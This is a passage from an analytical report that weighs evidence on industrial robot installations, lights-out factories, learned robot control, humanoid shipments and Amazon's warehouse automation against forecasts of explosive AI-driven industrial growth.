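Food and drink companies installed only 4% of the world's new robots in 2024. Demand outside the three main industries can also be erratic. In China, food and drink installations rose 86% in 2024 and fell 37% in 2025, while textile installations fell 92%.

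China's metal and machinery industry installed 44% more robots in 2025 than the year before. This is the most interesting figure for the fast-growth forecasts, because Binder expects machine makers to expand more than almost any other industry in an industrial explosion. But one good year is weak evidence, as the food figures show, and these robots may be replacing workers rather than raising output.

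The world would have about 10 million industrial robots at the end of 2033 if the stock grew 9% a year, and 1.28 billion if it doubled every year. Doubling the stock in one year would take about 5.2 million installations, nearly nine times the number in 2025.

The IFR expects far slower growth. It forecasts 655,000 robot installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7.5% a year from 2025. For China it expects 5% to 10% a year, according to Xinhua. Its short-term forecasts have been fairly accurate. Its 2025 yearbook forecast 575,000 installations for that year, about 5% below the actual number. But its forecasts largely assume the same kinds of robots and customers as today, so they would probably miss the start of explosive growth.

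The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence against Binder's forecast of yearly doubling, which depends on AI that nobody has built yet. It does show that this doubling had not begun by the end of 2025.

### What can run unattended

Assembly's *Lights-out automation* defines a lights-out plant strictly, as one where human hands never touch the product. Most plants that companies call lights-out meet a looser standard, such as having one workshop that runs by itself at night.

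In *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, Singh (2026) writes that the most convincing results come from factories that make large numbers of very similar parts. A machining cell that produces one part for weeks can work through the night if it has a robot to load it, gauges to check each part, sensors to detect worn tools, and a way to clear away metal chips and coolant. A change of product or one fixture that drifts out of position can stop it. Companies with short production runs seldom earn back the cost of this equipment.

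Breakdowns are the other problem. Software can predict some of them, but many factories have only what Singh calls digital shadows. These are dashboards that display sensor readings but can't act on them, so a worker has to be on duty to monitor them.

An unattended failure can also be very expensive. *Working Without Workers*, an older newspaper article, describes a company that took an order for parts in a costly alloy. A die broke one night when nobody was there, and the machine could not alert the managers. In the morning they found parts all over the floor, and the company had lost its profit for the quarter.

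### FANUC and the razor factory

FANUC's robot plant in Oshino, near Mount Fuji, is the best-known lights-out factory, but the usual description of it is slightly exaggerated. IMD reported that it runs without human supervision, whereas Tilley, of the consultancy McKinsey, describes a FANUC plant in the same village where four workers per shift supervise robots that build robots.

That plant is one of many in the compound, where Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, found more than 2,700 robots at work across 20 factories. The robots' share of the work depends on the product. Servo amplifiers power the motors in FANUC's machines, and FANUC (2026) says robots carry out every step in making them, from mounting the circuit boards to testing. In the factory for injection-moulding machines, people assemble heavy units with help from collaborative robots. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*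 shows a similar arrangement for machine-tool spindles.

The longest unattended runs involve machining. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) describes a FANUC system for 720 hours (30 days) of continuous production without people. Kusuda argues that most accounts credit the robots and leave out the material-handling system, without which the robots would have run out of parts.

FANUC has since automated some of the preparation too. At the motor-parts factory it consolidated in June 2024, an automatic warehouse supplies the lathes, and machines refill the cutting fluid and change the jaws that grip the metal. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* also says that better ventilation has made the air safe for people, who evidently still go in.

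The head of FANUC's European business said in *Leading by example* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2021) that only a handful of people work in some of the company's factories. Most factory staff are engineers, who receive an alarm on their phones when something goes wrong. FANUC as a whole had 10,113 employees in March 2025, including those who design, sell and repair its products. Much of the labour behind a FANUC robot is therefore probably done outside the assembly hall, elsewhere in the company or at its suppliers.

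Tilley gives one other clear headcount, for a Philips electric razor factory in the Netherlands. It had nine production workers and more than 14 times as many robots, or at least 127. Razors are close to ideal for automated production because they are small and sell in large numbers with few variations.

### Phones and machine tools in China

AFP's *China's smaller manufacturers look to catch the automation wave* (2025) describes a Xiaomi plant as a dark factory, where robotic arms and sensors can make smartphones without people. The article doesn't say how many people the plant employs. A production line that runs without workers could still need a large staff to maintain the machines, receive parts and rebuild the line for next year's model.

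A factory in Shenyang is more relevant to whether industry could reproduce itself, because it makes parts for machine tools. People's Daily Online's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026) describes a workshop at Shenyang Machine Tool where, late at night, driverless carts bring parts to more than ten large machining centres with almost nobody in sight. A manager said that each worker used to tend one or two machines at most and load them by hand, and that productivity had risen 50%. The company has converted three workshops this way.

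The workshop's AI system also watches for fires and for people smoking, so the workshop can't be empty all the time. If the manager's figure is right, the 50% gain is about as much as an economy grows in a decade at 4% a year.

The same article calls an iron-ore processing plant a "dark factory", although the plant still has staff, who now run everything from a control centre two kilometres away.

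### Car factories

Chinese news reports have described Chang'an's electric-car factory in Chongqing as a dark factory with around 1,400 robots. A plant could have that many robots in its welding and paint shops and still employ hundreds of people to fit wiring and seats, so the robot count does not show that the factory runs without workers.

Probably no car plant is completely dark. Naked Capitalism's blog post *The Economist Wrecks Its Limited Credibility in Article on Dark Factories* sets out to show how far ahead China is, yet concedes that China has no dark factory for whole cars, because a couple of operations still use people. It adds that Chinese companies use dark factories to make most of the components, and cites a trade-press forecast that fully dark car plants will arrive by 2030.

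*Robots are everywhere in Hyundai's Georgia plant, but they can't do everything* (Hansen, 2026) describes general assembly at Hyundai's Metaplant near Savannah, Georgia. At this stage, a painted body receives its seats, wiring, glass and wheels. The plant's chief administrative officer said that most plants might have 30 robots in general assembly, while the Metaplant has over 300, but it also has 500 people.

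Some of those people supervise machines from tablets. Others work seat belts into position or check that buttons have snapped into place, tasks poorly suited to a robot that follows a fixed path. Elsewhere in the plant, where many steps have no workers in sight, automated sleds carry parts, robotic arms lift doors and engine blocks, and robot dogs look for defects.

The site employed more than 3,800 people at the end of 2025, over seven times the number in general assembly. Hyundai has promised 8,100 full-time jobs by 2031 in return for incentives worth an estimated $2.1 billion, so it has a financial reason not to cut jobs as fast as it could. Even so, Hyundai expects to expand one of the most automated car factories in the United States by hiring, whereas an industrial explosion would require factories to grow without adding workers.

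| Plant | Product | Work done without people | Known staff | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, Oshino | Robots | Most assembly and testing | Four per shift in one plant | The company and a consultant |
| Philips, Netherlands | Razors | Most production | Nine production workers | A consultant |
| Xiaomi | Phones | Reportedly all assembly | None given | A news agency |
| Shenyang Machine Tool | Machine-tool parts | Carrying, loading and cutting | None given | State media and a manager |
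| Chang'an, Chongqing | Electric cars | Unclear | None given | Chinese news reports |
| Hyundai, Georgia | Electric cars | Many steps in welding, lifting and carrying | 500 in general assembly, over 3,800 on site | An executive and official records |

### How common dark factories are

In *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (January 2026), The Economist argues that most companies are still far from having factories with only machines. It expects AI to make factories smaller and more flexible, and workers to remain essential for now.

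Naked Capitalism objects that the article ignores China's dark factories. The complaint is reasonable, because the article describes no Chinese plant and relies heavily on two factories owned by Siemens, which sells automation equipment. But the post exaggerates in claiming that the article never mentions China, since the article does mention Chinese robot suppliers.

The post's evidence is not strong either. Most of it is a list of headlines and videos, and the main number is a market-research estimate that the world spent $119 billion on dark factories in 2024. IFR's *What's Next in Automation* (2026) puts the yearly turnover of the whole robotics industry, including software and accessories, at $50 billion, so the $119 billion almost certainly includes a lot of ordinary equipment in factories with many workers.

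China's official statistics have a similar problem, because a "smart factory" can have thousands of workers. People's Daily Online reports about 56,000 basic smart factories, 9,000 advanced ones, 500 excellent ones and 15 flagships. By contrast, AFP visited a printing company near Shanghai that had tracked its orders with pen and paper until two years earlier. The head of the company that supplied its new software thinks factories will "always be hybrid", because owners want profits rather than factories without workers.

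One commenter on the Naked Capitalism post suggests that cheap loans and grants have led Chinese companies to automate jobs that people could do for less. If so, some dark factories would exist because the government subsidises them rather than because automation is profitable.

GlobalData expects the number of fully automated factories to rise from a handful in mid-2026 to hundreds by 2030, according to *What do dark factories mean for the energy transition?* (Atkinson, 2026). If a handful means five and hundreds means 300, the number would double about every nine months. Even so, 300 factories would be a tiny part of world manufacturing, and GlobalData expects them to need people for maintenance, complex repairs and unusual problems. It also thinks companies will mostly automate single lines and cells first, since building a fully automated plant from scratch is easier than converting an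 old one.

A staffed Siemens factory may be a better guide to growth than any dark factory. The Economist reports that the plant in Amberg, which makes 1,500 varieties of machine controller, produces about 20 times as much as it did in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers. Output per worker has therefore doubled about every eight and a half years. Growth without extra labour at a maker of industrial equipment would support Binder's forecast, but Amberg's growth has been about an eighth as fast as the forecast. Some of the gain may have come from simpler designs or buying more finished parts.

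### Earlier predictions of workerless factories

In the 1980s, General Motors chairman Roger Smith planned a lights-out "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan. According to The Economist, the robots couldn't tell car models apart, fit bumpers or paint properly, and GM eventually closed the plant. Managers at IBM had similar hopes at the time, and one later conceded in *Working Without Workers* that they had imagined eventually needing no people at all.

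Robots now paint cars routinely, so Smith was partly just early. Later plans ran into problems that have lasted longer.

In 2011 Terry Gou, the head of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, said the company would have a million robots within three years, about as many as the whole world was using at the time. In 2016 it had roughly 40,000. Some of its automation worked well, and The Economist notes that robots which once attached the home button to iPhones later installed microchips. David Bourne, a roboticist who worked on some of Foxconn's projects, said that automation is amazing when it works, "but when something breaks, God knows what happens". Apple, Foxconn's largest customer, abandoned many of its own attempts to automate assembly after its engineers concluded that people were better at putting iPhones together, according to an article in The Information quoted by a Naked Capitalism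 commenter.

Tesla tried to automate much of the final assembly of its Model 3 and fell far behind its production targets. In April 2018 Elon Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated. The company removed a complicated network of conveyors and gave more work to people. Musk later described a robot that was supposed to lay fluffy fibreglass mats on battery packs but kept failing to pick them up. Tesla stopped using the mats after engineers tested whether they made the car quieter and found no difference.

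Removing the mat was cheaper than building a better robot, and a lot of successful automation has happened this way. Soft Machines' *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future* argues that factories have never automated by swapping each worker for a robot, and criticises AI forecasters for imagining that they will. Instead, companies redesign the product or the process until a simple machine can handle it. This could make full automation easier to reach than the difficulty of copying human hands suggests, but the redesign takes engineers, at least until AI can do their work.

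Robot makers have also been too optimistic. According to Fritz, Seiwert and Reimann, FANUC's chief executive said in 2018 that robots could replace half the workers in final vehicle assembly in the medium term. In the company's demonstration, a robot only put a spare wheel into the boot of a car, and a person tightened it. Eight years later, the Metaplant has ten times the usual number of robots in general assembly and still needs 500 people there.

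The most repeated prediction comes from the research firm Gartner. In the fuller version in circulation, 60% of manufacturers would have more than two completely lights-out processes in at least one of their plants by the middle of the 2020s. People often quote it as the much stronger claim that 60% would have lights-out factories. Under the fuller version, a company with 50 factories and 100,000 workers would qualify if one factory had an unattended machining cell, paint booth and parts store.

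Even the weaker version was probably wrong for manufacturers in general. Müller wrote in 2025 that the share of companies using any robots was still rather small, and without robots, few companies that make solid goods could run three processes unattended. The weaker version may be true of the largest manufacturers, which are the most likely to be Gartner's clients, and of chemical companies, whose processes don't need robots.

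## Robots that learn their tasks, including humanoids

A robot that repeats recorded motions can't fit a cable that hangs differently each time, which is one reason Hyundai still needs 500 people in general assembly. Many companies now train robots on examples of a task instead of programming every movement. By late 2026, the best of these robots could do a simple job most of the time if their developers had trained them on that job in the same place. In unfamiliar places they usually failed, and few of them were working in factories.

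### From camera images to joint movements

Most of these robots run a vision-language-action model, or VLA. This is a neural network that takes in camera images, a written instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints, and produces a short series of movements. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) writes it as a probability distribution:

p(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₘ | oₜ)

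Here oₜ is everything the robot observes at time t, and each a is one set of commands. For a Franka, a research arm with seven joints, each set contains eight numbers: one target angle per joint and one value for the gripper.

Suppose the instruction is to put a marker in a holder. The first part of the network, which developers have already trained on pictures and text from the web, converts the camera images and the instruction into numbers that represent where the marker is and what to do with it. In many models, a second part starts with random commands and refines them in several passes into a smooth motion, perhaps a second long. The arm makes the motion, the cameras take new pictures, and the model predicts the next motion. If the marker rolls away, the new pictures show where it went and the arm follows.

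Siemens engineers who tried a vision-language-action (VLA) model in a factory found it critical to compute the robot arm's next motion while the arm was still making the previous one, so that it would not stop and wait for the model (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026, *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*).

A VLA turns images directly into commands without predicting what the robot's movements will do. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes this as a fundamental limitation of the VLAs that run convenience-store robots in Japan. Some newer models predict both the movement and its result. For example, Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, trained *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) mostly on video before adding robot actions.

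### Where the training data comes from

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but almost nobody had recorded the joint angles of robots doing chores. Robot companies therefore have to produce most of their training data themselves.

These robots usually learn through teleoperation. A person steers the robot through the task with a virtual-reality headset, or by moving a second arm that the robot copies, while a computer records the images and joint angles. Training then adjusts a neural network until its commands resemble the person's. The Siemens team recorded 2,535 attempts on site, about ten hours in all, for a single packing job.

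China is building centres to collect such data. One in Cixi has 40 robots and expects to provide just over 90 hours of effective training a day, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). A day's training would be enough for about nine jobs like the one at Siemens, but it averages little more than two hours per robot. Resetting the objects after each attempt probably takes up much of the rest of the day.

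Robots that learn by copying people see few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because skilled operators make few. After a small error, the robot sees images unlike any in its training, which makes a larger error more likely. Siemens therefore recorded 242 recoveries from failed grasps and similar problems. But the operators had to cause these problems deliberately, and the engineers thought they might differ from the ones the robot got into by itself. The engineers recommend letting the robot practise and having a person take over when it goes wrong.

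Other sources of data are cheaper but less direct. Simulated robots can practise around the clock, but *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that simulated camera images and object movements differ from real ones. The American company Generalist AI trained the base of its GEN-1 model without any robot data, according to The Robot Report. The company says the model then needs only about an hour of robot recordings for each new task. If that holds in factories, collecting data will soon stop being a serious obstacle.

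### Why 99% is not enough

If a task has 50 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it will finish the task about 61% of the time (0.99^50).

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

In the table, every failure is final. A robot that notices a missed grasp and tries again does much better. If a step succeeds 99% of the time, one retry at the same odds raises that to 99.99%, which is why data on recovering from mistakes is so valuable. A retry doesn't help if the robot has torn the bag or dropped the part out of reach.

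A demonstration video shows one success, and a company can keep filming until it gets one. A factory manager needs to know how often the robot will need help. *Habilis-β* (2026), which introduces another VLA, argues that the main burden in production is often how frequently people must intervene over hours of work, as small errors build up or the robot freezes.

For a job that takes 30 seconds, a 97% success rate means 3.6 failures an hour. If each failure takes three minutes to fix, one person could look after at most five robots, or 16 at a 99% success rate.

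### Benchmarks with real robots

RoboColosseum is the largest recent test of learned skills. In September and October 2026, paid testers at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, made up tasks with whatever objects were there. They ran two AI systems on each task, one after the other, without knowing which was which. Nobody steered the robots during the tests, and the systems had no training on the particular tasks.

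After 5,699 of these comparisons, no system had succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, such as stacking or opening things. The systems succeeded 31% of the time on tasks that testers rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on those rated 9 or 10.

General-purpose AI models did surprisingly well in direct comparisons with specialised robot models. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 got about 12 percentage points further through the tasks and GPT-6 Astra got 11 points further, but Grok 4.7 got 7.5 points less far. This is some evidence that progress in general AI carries over to robots, which would make forecasts of AI-run industry more plausible.

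The researchers also trained five vision-language-action models on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, then tested each model 25 times per task. The results were far better, except on the humanoid.

| Robot | Best model | Average success on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | GR00T N1.7, from Nvidia | 82% |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5, from Physical Intelligence | 84% |
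| YAM, a pair of arms | π0.5 | 94% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | None | 0% |

Average success rates don't show how much a model's skill varies between tasks. One model opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never got the marker into its holder. Another put the marker in its holder 88% of the time but never opened the drawer. A factory would therefore have to test a robot on each job separately.

No model finished any task on the humanoid. Yet people with headsets had steered the same robot through each task 100 times to make the training data, so its body was capable of the work. This supports Cotra's claim that poor control is the main limit on humanoids, but it doesn't resolve Lee's doubts about whether the hardware would last.

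*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a smaller benchmark, measured how quickly four VLAs moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The best took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the same arm remotely. That figure counts each unrecoverable failure as four minutes, so it reflects mistakes as well as slow movement. A person using their own hands would presumably be faster than the remote operator.

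Binder's central case assumes that one robot replaces four employees by working at a person's pace all year. A robot working at a seventh of that pace would replace a little over half an employee. Arkhangelskiy tested the models with their standard training recipes, so a specialist could probably get them to perform better.

### Results from factories

Siemens tried its packing robot at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two arms had to take a transparent bag from a pile, fit it into a box beside the product, and press it flat so that the box would close. The bag held a manual and a cable, which a person would settle by shaking it. The model couldn't learn to shake the bag, partly because it had no memory, so the engineers had the arm lift the bag and let gravity settle the contents.

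The team did not publish the success rates, which "did not meet expectations", but they can be roughly inferred. In the two hardest trials, each with a pile of 30 bags, the published shares of each type of failure are all multiples of one-thirteenth, so there were probably at least 13 failures per trial and a success rate no higher than about 57%. In most failed attempts, some of the contents ended up on top of the product. The engineers traced many failures to cameras that couldn't see the objects well, which should be easier to fix than a lack of dexterity.

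Companies that sell robots report much better numbers. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports Generalist's claim that GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks, against about 64% for its previous model, and works up to three times as fast. The company chose the tasks and measured the results itself. Even Generalist AI claims only that the model "can begin to master simple tasks".

In Chinese clothing factories, robots from the company Aitu separate pieces of fabric and lay them out for sewing machines. Aitu reports 97% success at separating one type of fabric for one product. At that rate, a robot that picked up a piece every 20 seconds would fail about every 11 minutes. Aitu expects a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. "Handling fabric is like picking up tofu," said Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, who added that the robots can't yet run a whole production flow without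 people.

Speed also depends on the job. A G2, the model that completed 2,283 tasks in Nanchang, tapped holes in an aluminium part on a car seat belt line in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a worker. The parts are rigid and identical, so a conventional robot arm in a cell could probably do this too. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, quotes an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

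People's Daily Online does not mention whether anyone could take over these robots remotely, and it gives no intervention rates.

### Who is using them

Most factory humanoids do one repetitive job at one workstation. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market-research firm, reports that groups of G2s are on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. The Chinese company UBTECH sells its Walker S industrial humanoids mainly to car and electronics manufacturers. Galbot, also Chinese, has tested its robots on CATL's battery lines.

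Western plans are smaller and later. The logistics company GXO intends to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The rollout depends on trials starting in 2027, in which the robots will pick, pack and sort goods and move containers. GXO would add at most 250 robots a year on average, about as many as AGIBOT shipped every five days in the first half of 2026. AGCO, which makes farm equipment, plans to put Agility's Digit humanoids to work at its Kansas factory in 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

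Amazon has gone further with learned control. HumanoidMegaHub reported in December 2026 that the company had built a robot model with 62 billion parameters, about nine times as many as FLUX 3 Action, and was running it on 500 robots. That is more than a demonstration, but Amazon may still drop the system. In October 2025 it announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several robotic arms, and by the following February it had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025).

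### Shipments, and where the robots went

Manufacturers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). They shipped 16,000 in all of 2025. If the fourth quarter matches the third, annual shipments will have more than tripled, a doubling time of about seven months.

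Trackers disagree about how many humanoid robots have shipped, but all show very fast growth. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), while IDC (2026) counted over 18,000. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 and IDC nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier by IDC's count (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*).

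Few of the robots went to work in industry. Counterpoint estimates these shares for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment, data collection and research | Over 60% |
| Service and guidance, including shops | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% |

Manufacturing's 13% share amounts to about 2,900 humanoids in six months. Factories installed conventional industrial robots at an average rate of roughly 300,000 per half-year in 2025, about 100 times as many. Manufacturing's share of humanoids may have fallen since, because parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

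Another research firm, SAG, puts "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70% of shipments in the same half-year, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing, warehousing and service add up to only 37%, so SAG probably counts some robots hired for entertainment as commercial.

Counterpoint has also been optimistic. *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027. By Counterpoint's own figures, their share was about 18% in early 2026, so it would have to quadruple in little more than a year.

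### Robots that build robots

Several companies say that robots now build robots in their factories, though so far the robots do only some of the steps. If machines did all the work, this would be the start of the industrial explosion that Binder and Forethought describe.

UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. The company says the plant can make 10,000 humanoids a year, or one every ten minutes (Kanchwala, 2026, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*). At one every ten minutes, a plant running one eight-hour shift a day would make 10,000 in about 208 days.

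UBTECH's own robots unload, stack and carry parts at the plant, and driverless vehicles move finished robots into storage. Final assembly uses collaborative arms, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators, which are hoists that take the weight of a part while a worker guides it into place. So people evidently still do some of the assembly, though Kanchwala doesn't say how many people. The plant's "smart brain" schedules orders, distributes materials and monitors quality, as an ordinary manufacturing execution system does.

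Actual output was much lower before the plant opened. UBTECH delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and aims to ship 5,000 of the Walker S series alone in the full year. The plant has about 15 square feet of floor space for each robot in its planned annual output, fairly close to the 11 that Denain and Rivière assumed. If the line reaches its planned speed, it will support their view that floor space won't limit production.

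Koetsier's *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (2026) reports that robots at Agile Robots in Munich assemble other robots, including the company's Agile ONE humanoid, but that people still do the trickiest work, such as the hands and final assembly. The company aims to ship thousands of units in 2026. Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker XPENG has begun automated production of its IRON humanoid. FANUC's robots have been assembling robots since 2001, so XPENG's factory is not the first of its kind.

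As with FANUC's robots, much of the labour of making these machines is probably done outside the assembly hall, and a robot that carries boxes between assembly stations does not reduce that labour.

Tesla has the most ambitious plan but has achieved the least so far. It shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025. In October 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla had started "early production" of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, and had installed most of a line that could make a million a year (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). He expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate, and plans to start shipping to customers in 2027. A million a year would be about 20 times the number of humanoids that all companies are likely to ship in 2026, and would need more planetary reducers than the world now makes.

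### Is the human shape worth it?

The main argument for humanoids is that factories are built for people. Doors, stairs, shelves and tools suit a body with two legs and two hands, so a humanoid could take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Forrester, a research firm, finds that early users get value from humanoids in such workplaces, especially where conventional automation falls short. One design that did many jobs could also sell in much larger numbers than machines specialized for each job, which would make it cheaper.

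However, a humanoid body is hard to control. A robot on two legs has to keep its balance while it works, and it can fall on someone. In RoboColosseum, a low-cost arm bolted in place succeeded 82% of the time, while the G1, which accounts for most of Unitree's humanoid shipments, never succeeded. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the G1's tasks involved walking, though buyers choose legged robots for their ability to walk.

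Manufacturers also seem to be concluding that factory robots don't need legs. Galbot's S1, built for heavy industrial loads, has two arms on a wheeled base, and TechRepublic reports that other Chinese companies are also turning to wheels because they are more stable and cost less. Factory floors are flat, so a robot loses little by not having legs. Shipment trackers count many of these wheeled robots as humanoids, so their figures are a poor measure of demand for robots with legs.

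Fast industrial growth would not depend on the humanoid shape, since Binder's robots include factory arms and self-driving excavators. Legs may matter more for repairs, because refineries have ladders and narrow walkways, and a haul truck can break down anywhere in a pit. People still do nearly all repairs, and a wheeled robot trained at a workbench could not reach many of the places where they are needed.

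## Warehouses, ports and driverless freight

Warehouses adopted wheeled robots long before robotic arms could reliably take products off shelves. Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026, but only a few thousand were arms that could pick things up, according to an interview with its robotics executive Scott Dresser recounted in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (Zhong, 2026). Outside warehouses, automated machines move containers at a small share of the world's ports, and driverless trucks carry almost none of the freight on public roads.

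### A parcel's route through the warehouse

Suppose a customer orders a bottle of shampoo from Amazon. The bottle arrived at the warehouse days earlier in a plastic crate, and someone "stowed" it by pushing it into a free space in a tall fabric shelf unit called a pod. Amazon spreads its products over the pods almost at random, so two workstations seldom need the same pod at once.

When an order arrives at an Amazon warehouse, software has to decide which copy of an item to use and which pod, or movable shelf, to fetch. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers Enables Humans and Robots* (2023) describes this problem. A pod that also holds something another customer wants is a good choice, because one trip can then serve both orders. A flat robot drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it to a workstation. Amazon acquired this system when it bought the robot maker Kiva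 in 2012. Before that, workers walked the aisles to find each item.

Amazon uses an AI model called DeepFleet to direct its robot traffic. Amazon says the model will cut the robots' travel time by 10% (Automated Warehouse, *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*). Parcel shipments would rise by less if people at the workstations couldn't keep up with the robots.

At most workstations, a person takes the bottle out of the pod. Amazon's newer warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, stores products in containers instead, and robots bring these to a comfortable height for the worker. Amazon says the system can hold more than 30 million items. After a person takes what they need, a robotic arm called Sparrow combines the contents of half-empty containers to save space.

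A person or a machine then packs the bottle. An arm called Robin lifts the parcel from a conveyor onto another mobile robot, which helps sort it by destination. Proteus robots push carts of parcels towards the trucks through areas they share with workers. People still do much of the loading, because parcels of many sizes have to fit tightly into a trailer.

### Why picking took longest

Amazon's fleet of Robin robotic arms had handled more than 2 billion parcels by 2023, and up to 6 million a day, according to *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023). Each arm can choose whichever parcel in the pile looks easiest to pick, and because it lifts upwards, gravity helps keep the others in place.

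Engineers improved the picking system's choices by training a model on past picks to predict which would succeed. In tests with over a million picks per method, the success rate rose from 92.28% to 93.73%. At 6 million picks a day, the increase would prevent about 87,000 failed picks daily.

A robot that picks from shelves has to find a particular product, even if it is behind three others. It may never have seen the product before, because a warehouse holds millions of different items and the range keeps changing. Elastic bands across the front of each compartment get in the way. The robot must also pull the item out sideways, which can drag neighbouring items onto the floor.

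Amazon ran public contests from 2015 to 2017 to encourage work on robotic picking. Correll, Bekris and colleagues noted in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) that people need about five to ten seconds per item. The 2017 winner took 30 seconds per attempt and grasped the item 72% of the time.

Amazon's current shelf-picking robot, Vulcan, uses one arm to open the elastic bands that hold items on the shelf and a suction cup on another arm to pull the item out. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, reports the outcomes of 6,561 customer requests that a working warehouse sent to the robot from January to March 2025.

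| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Picked successfully | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Tried to pick and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Found no safe way to pick, so a person did it | 1,270 | 19.4% |
| Other faults, such as failing to open the bands | 134 | 2.0% |

The 91% success rate that Amazon emphasises covers only the 5,157 requests in which the robot tried to take the item. Software had already removed many difficult requests. In more than 60% of unscreened requests, the robot found no way to pick the item. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three-quarters of its products. If those products made up three-quarters of requests, the robot would complete about 54% of all picks, and people would do the rest.

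Giving up on a pick is safe, but another robot must then carry the pod to a human workstation, which can cause congestion. Dropping an item is worse. A robot can easily retry a failed pick if the item stays in place, but an item that falls on the floor may block other robots until a person removes it, according to *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025).

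Robots come closer to human speed at stowing. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) report in *Stow* that Amazon's robots stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. The robots succeeded in 86% of 100,000 attempts and dropped something in nearly 4%. At the March pace, each robot would drop about ten items an hour.

One person checks incoming items and feeds three of these robots. Together they stow 672 items an hour, nearly three times as many as that person could stow alone, although someone must also repair the robots and pick up the items they drop. Amazon's workers stow items more than 14 billion times a year. At 243 items an hour per worker, that takes about 58 million hours, or 29,000 full-time jobs. If robots did all of this work at the March 2025 rate, they would eliminate at most about 18,000 of those jobs, a little over 1% of Amazon's workforce.

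These trials are more than a year old. Amazon expects to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

### Amazon's robots and its workforce

Amazon has more than 1.5 million employees, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, suggests it may also have as many as 1.5 million robots, but this is a loose estimate. The Independent reported in 2025 that robots assisted with about 75% of Amazon's deliveries. They did not necessarily replace people on those orders, since a robot that only carries a shelf to a worker counts as assisting.

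In October 2025, the New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team aimed to automate 75% of operations. Executives hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the US workforce, which would mean avoiding more than 600,000 hires. Amazon replied that the documents showed the view of one team and not the company's overall hiring plans.

The plan was mainly to avoid hiring, although headlines such as *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) make it sound like mass layoffs. Doubling sales in eight or nine years with the same staff would be about as fast as Siemens' Amberg factory has raised its output per worker since 1989, and much slower than an industrial explosion.

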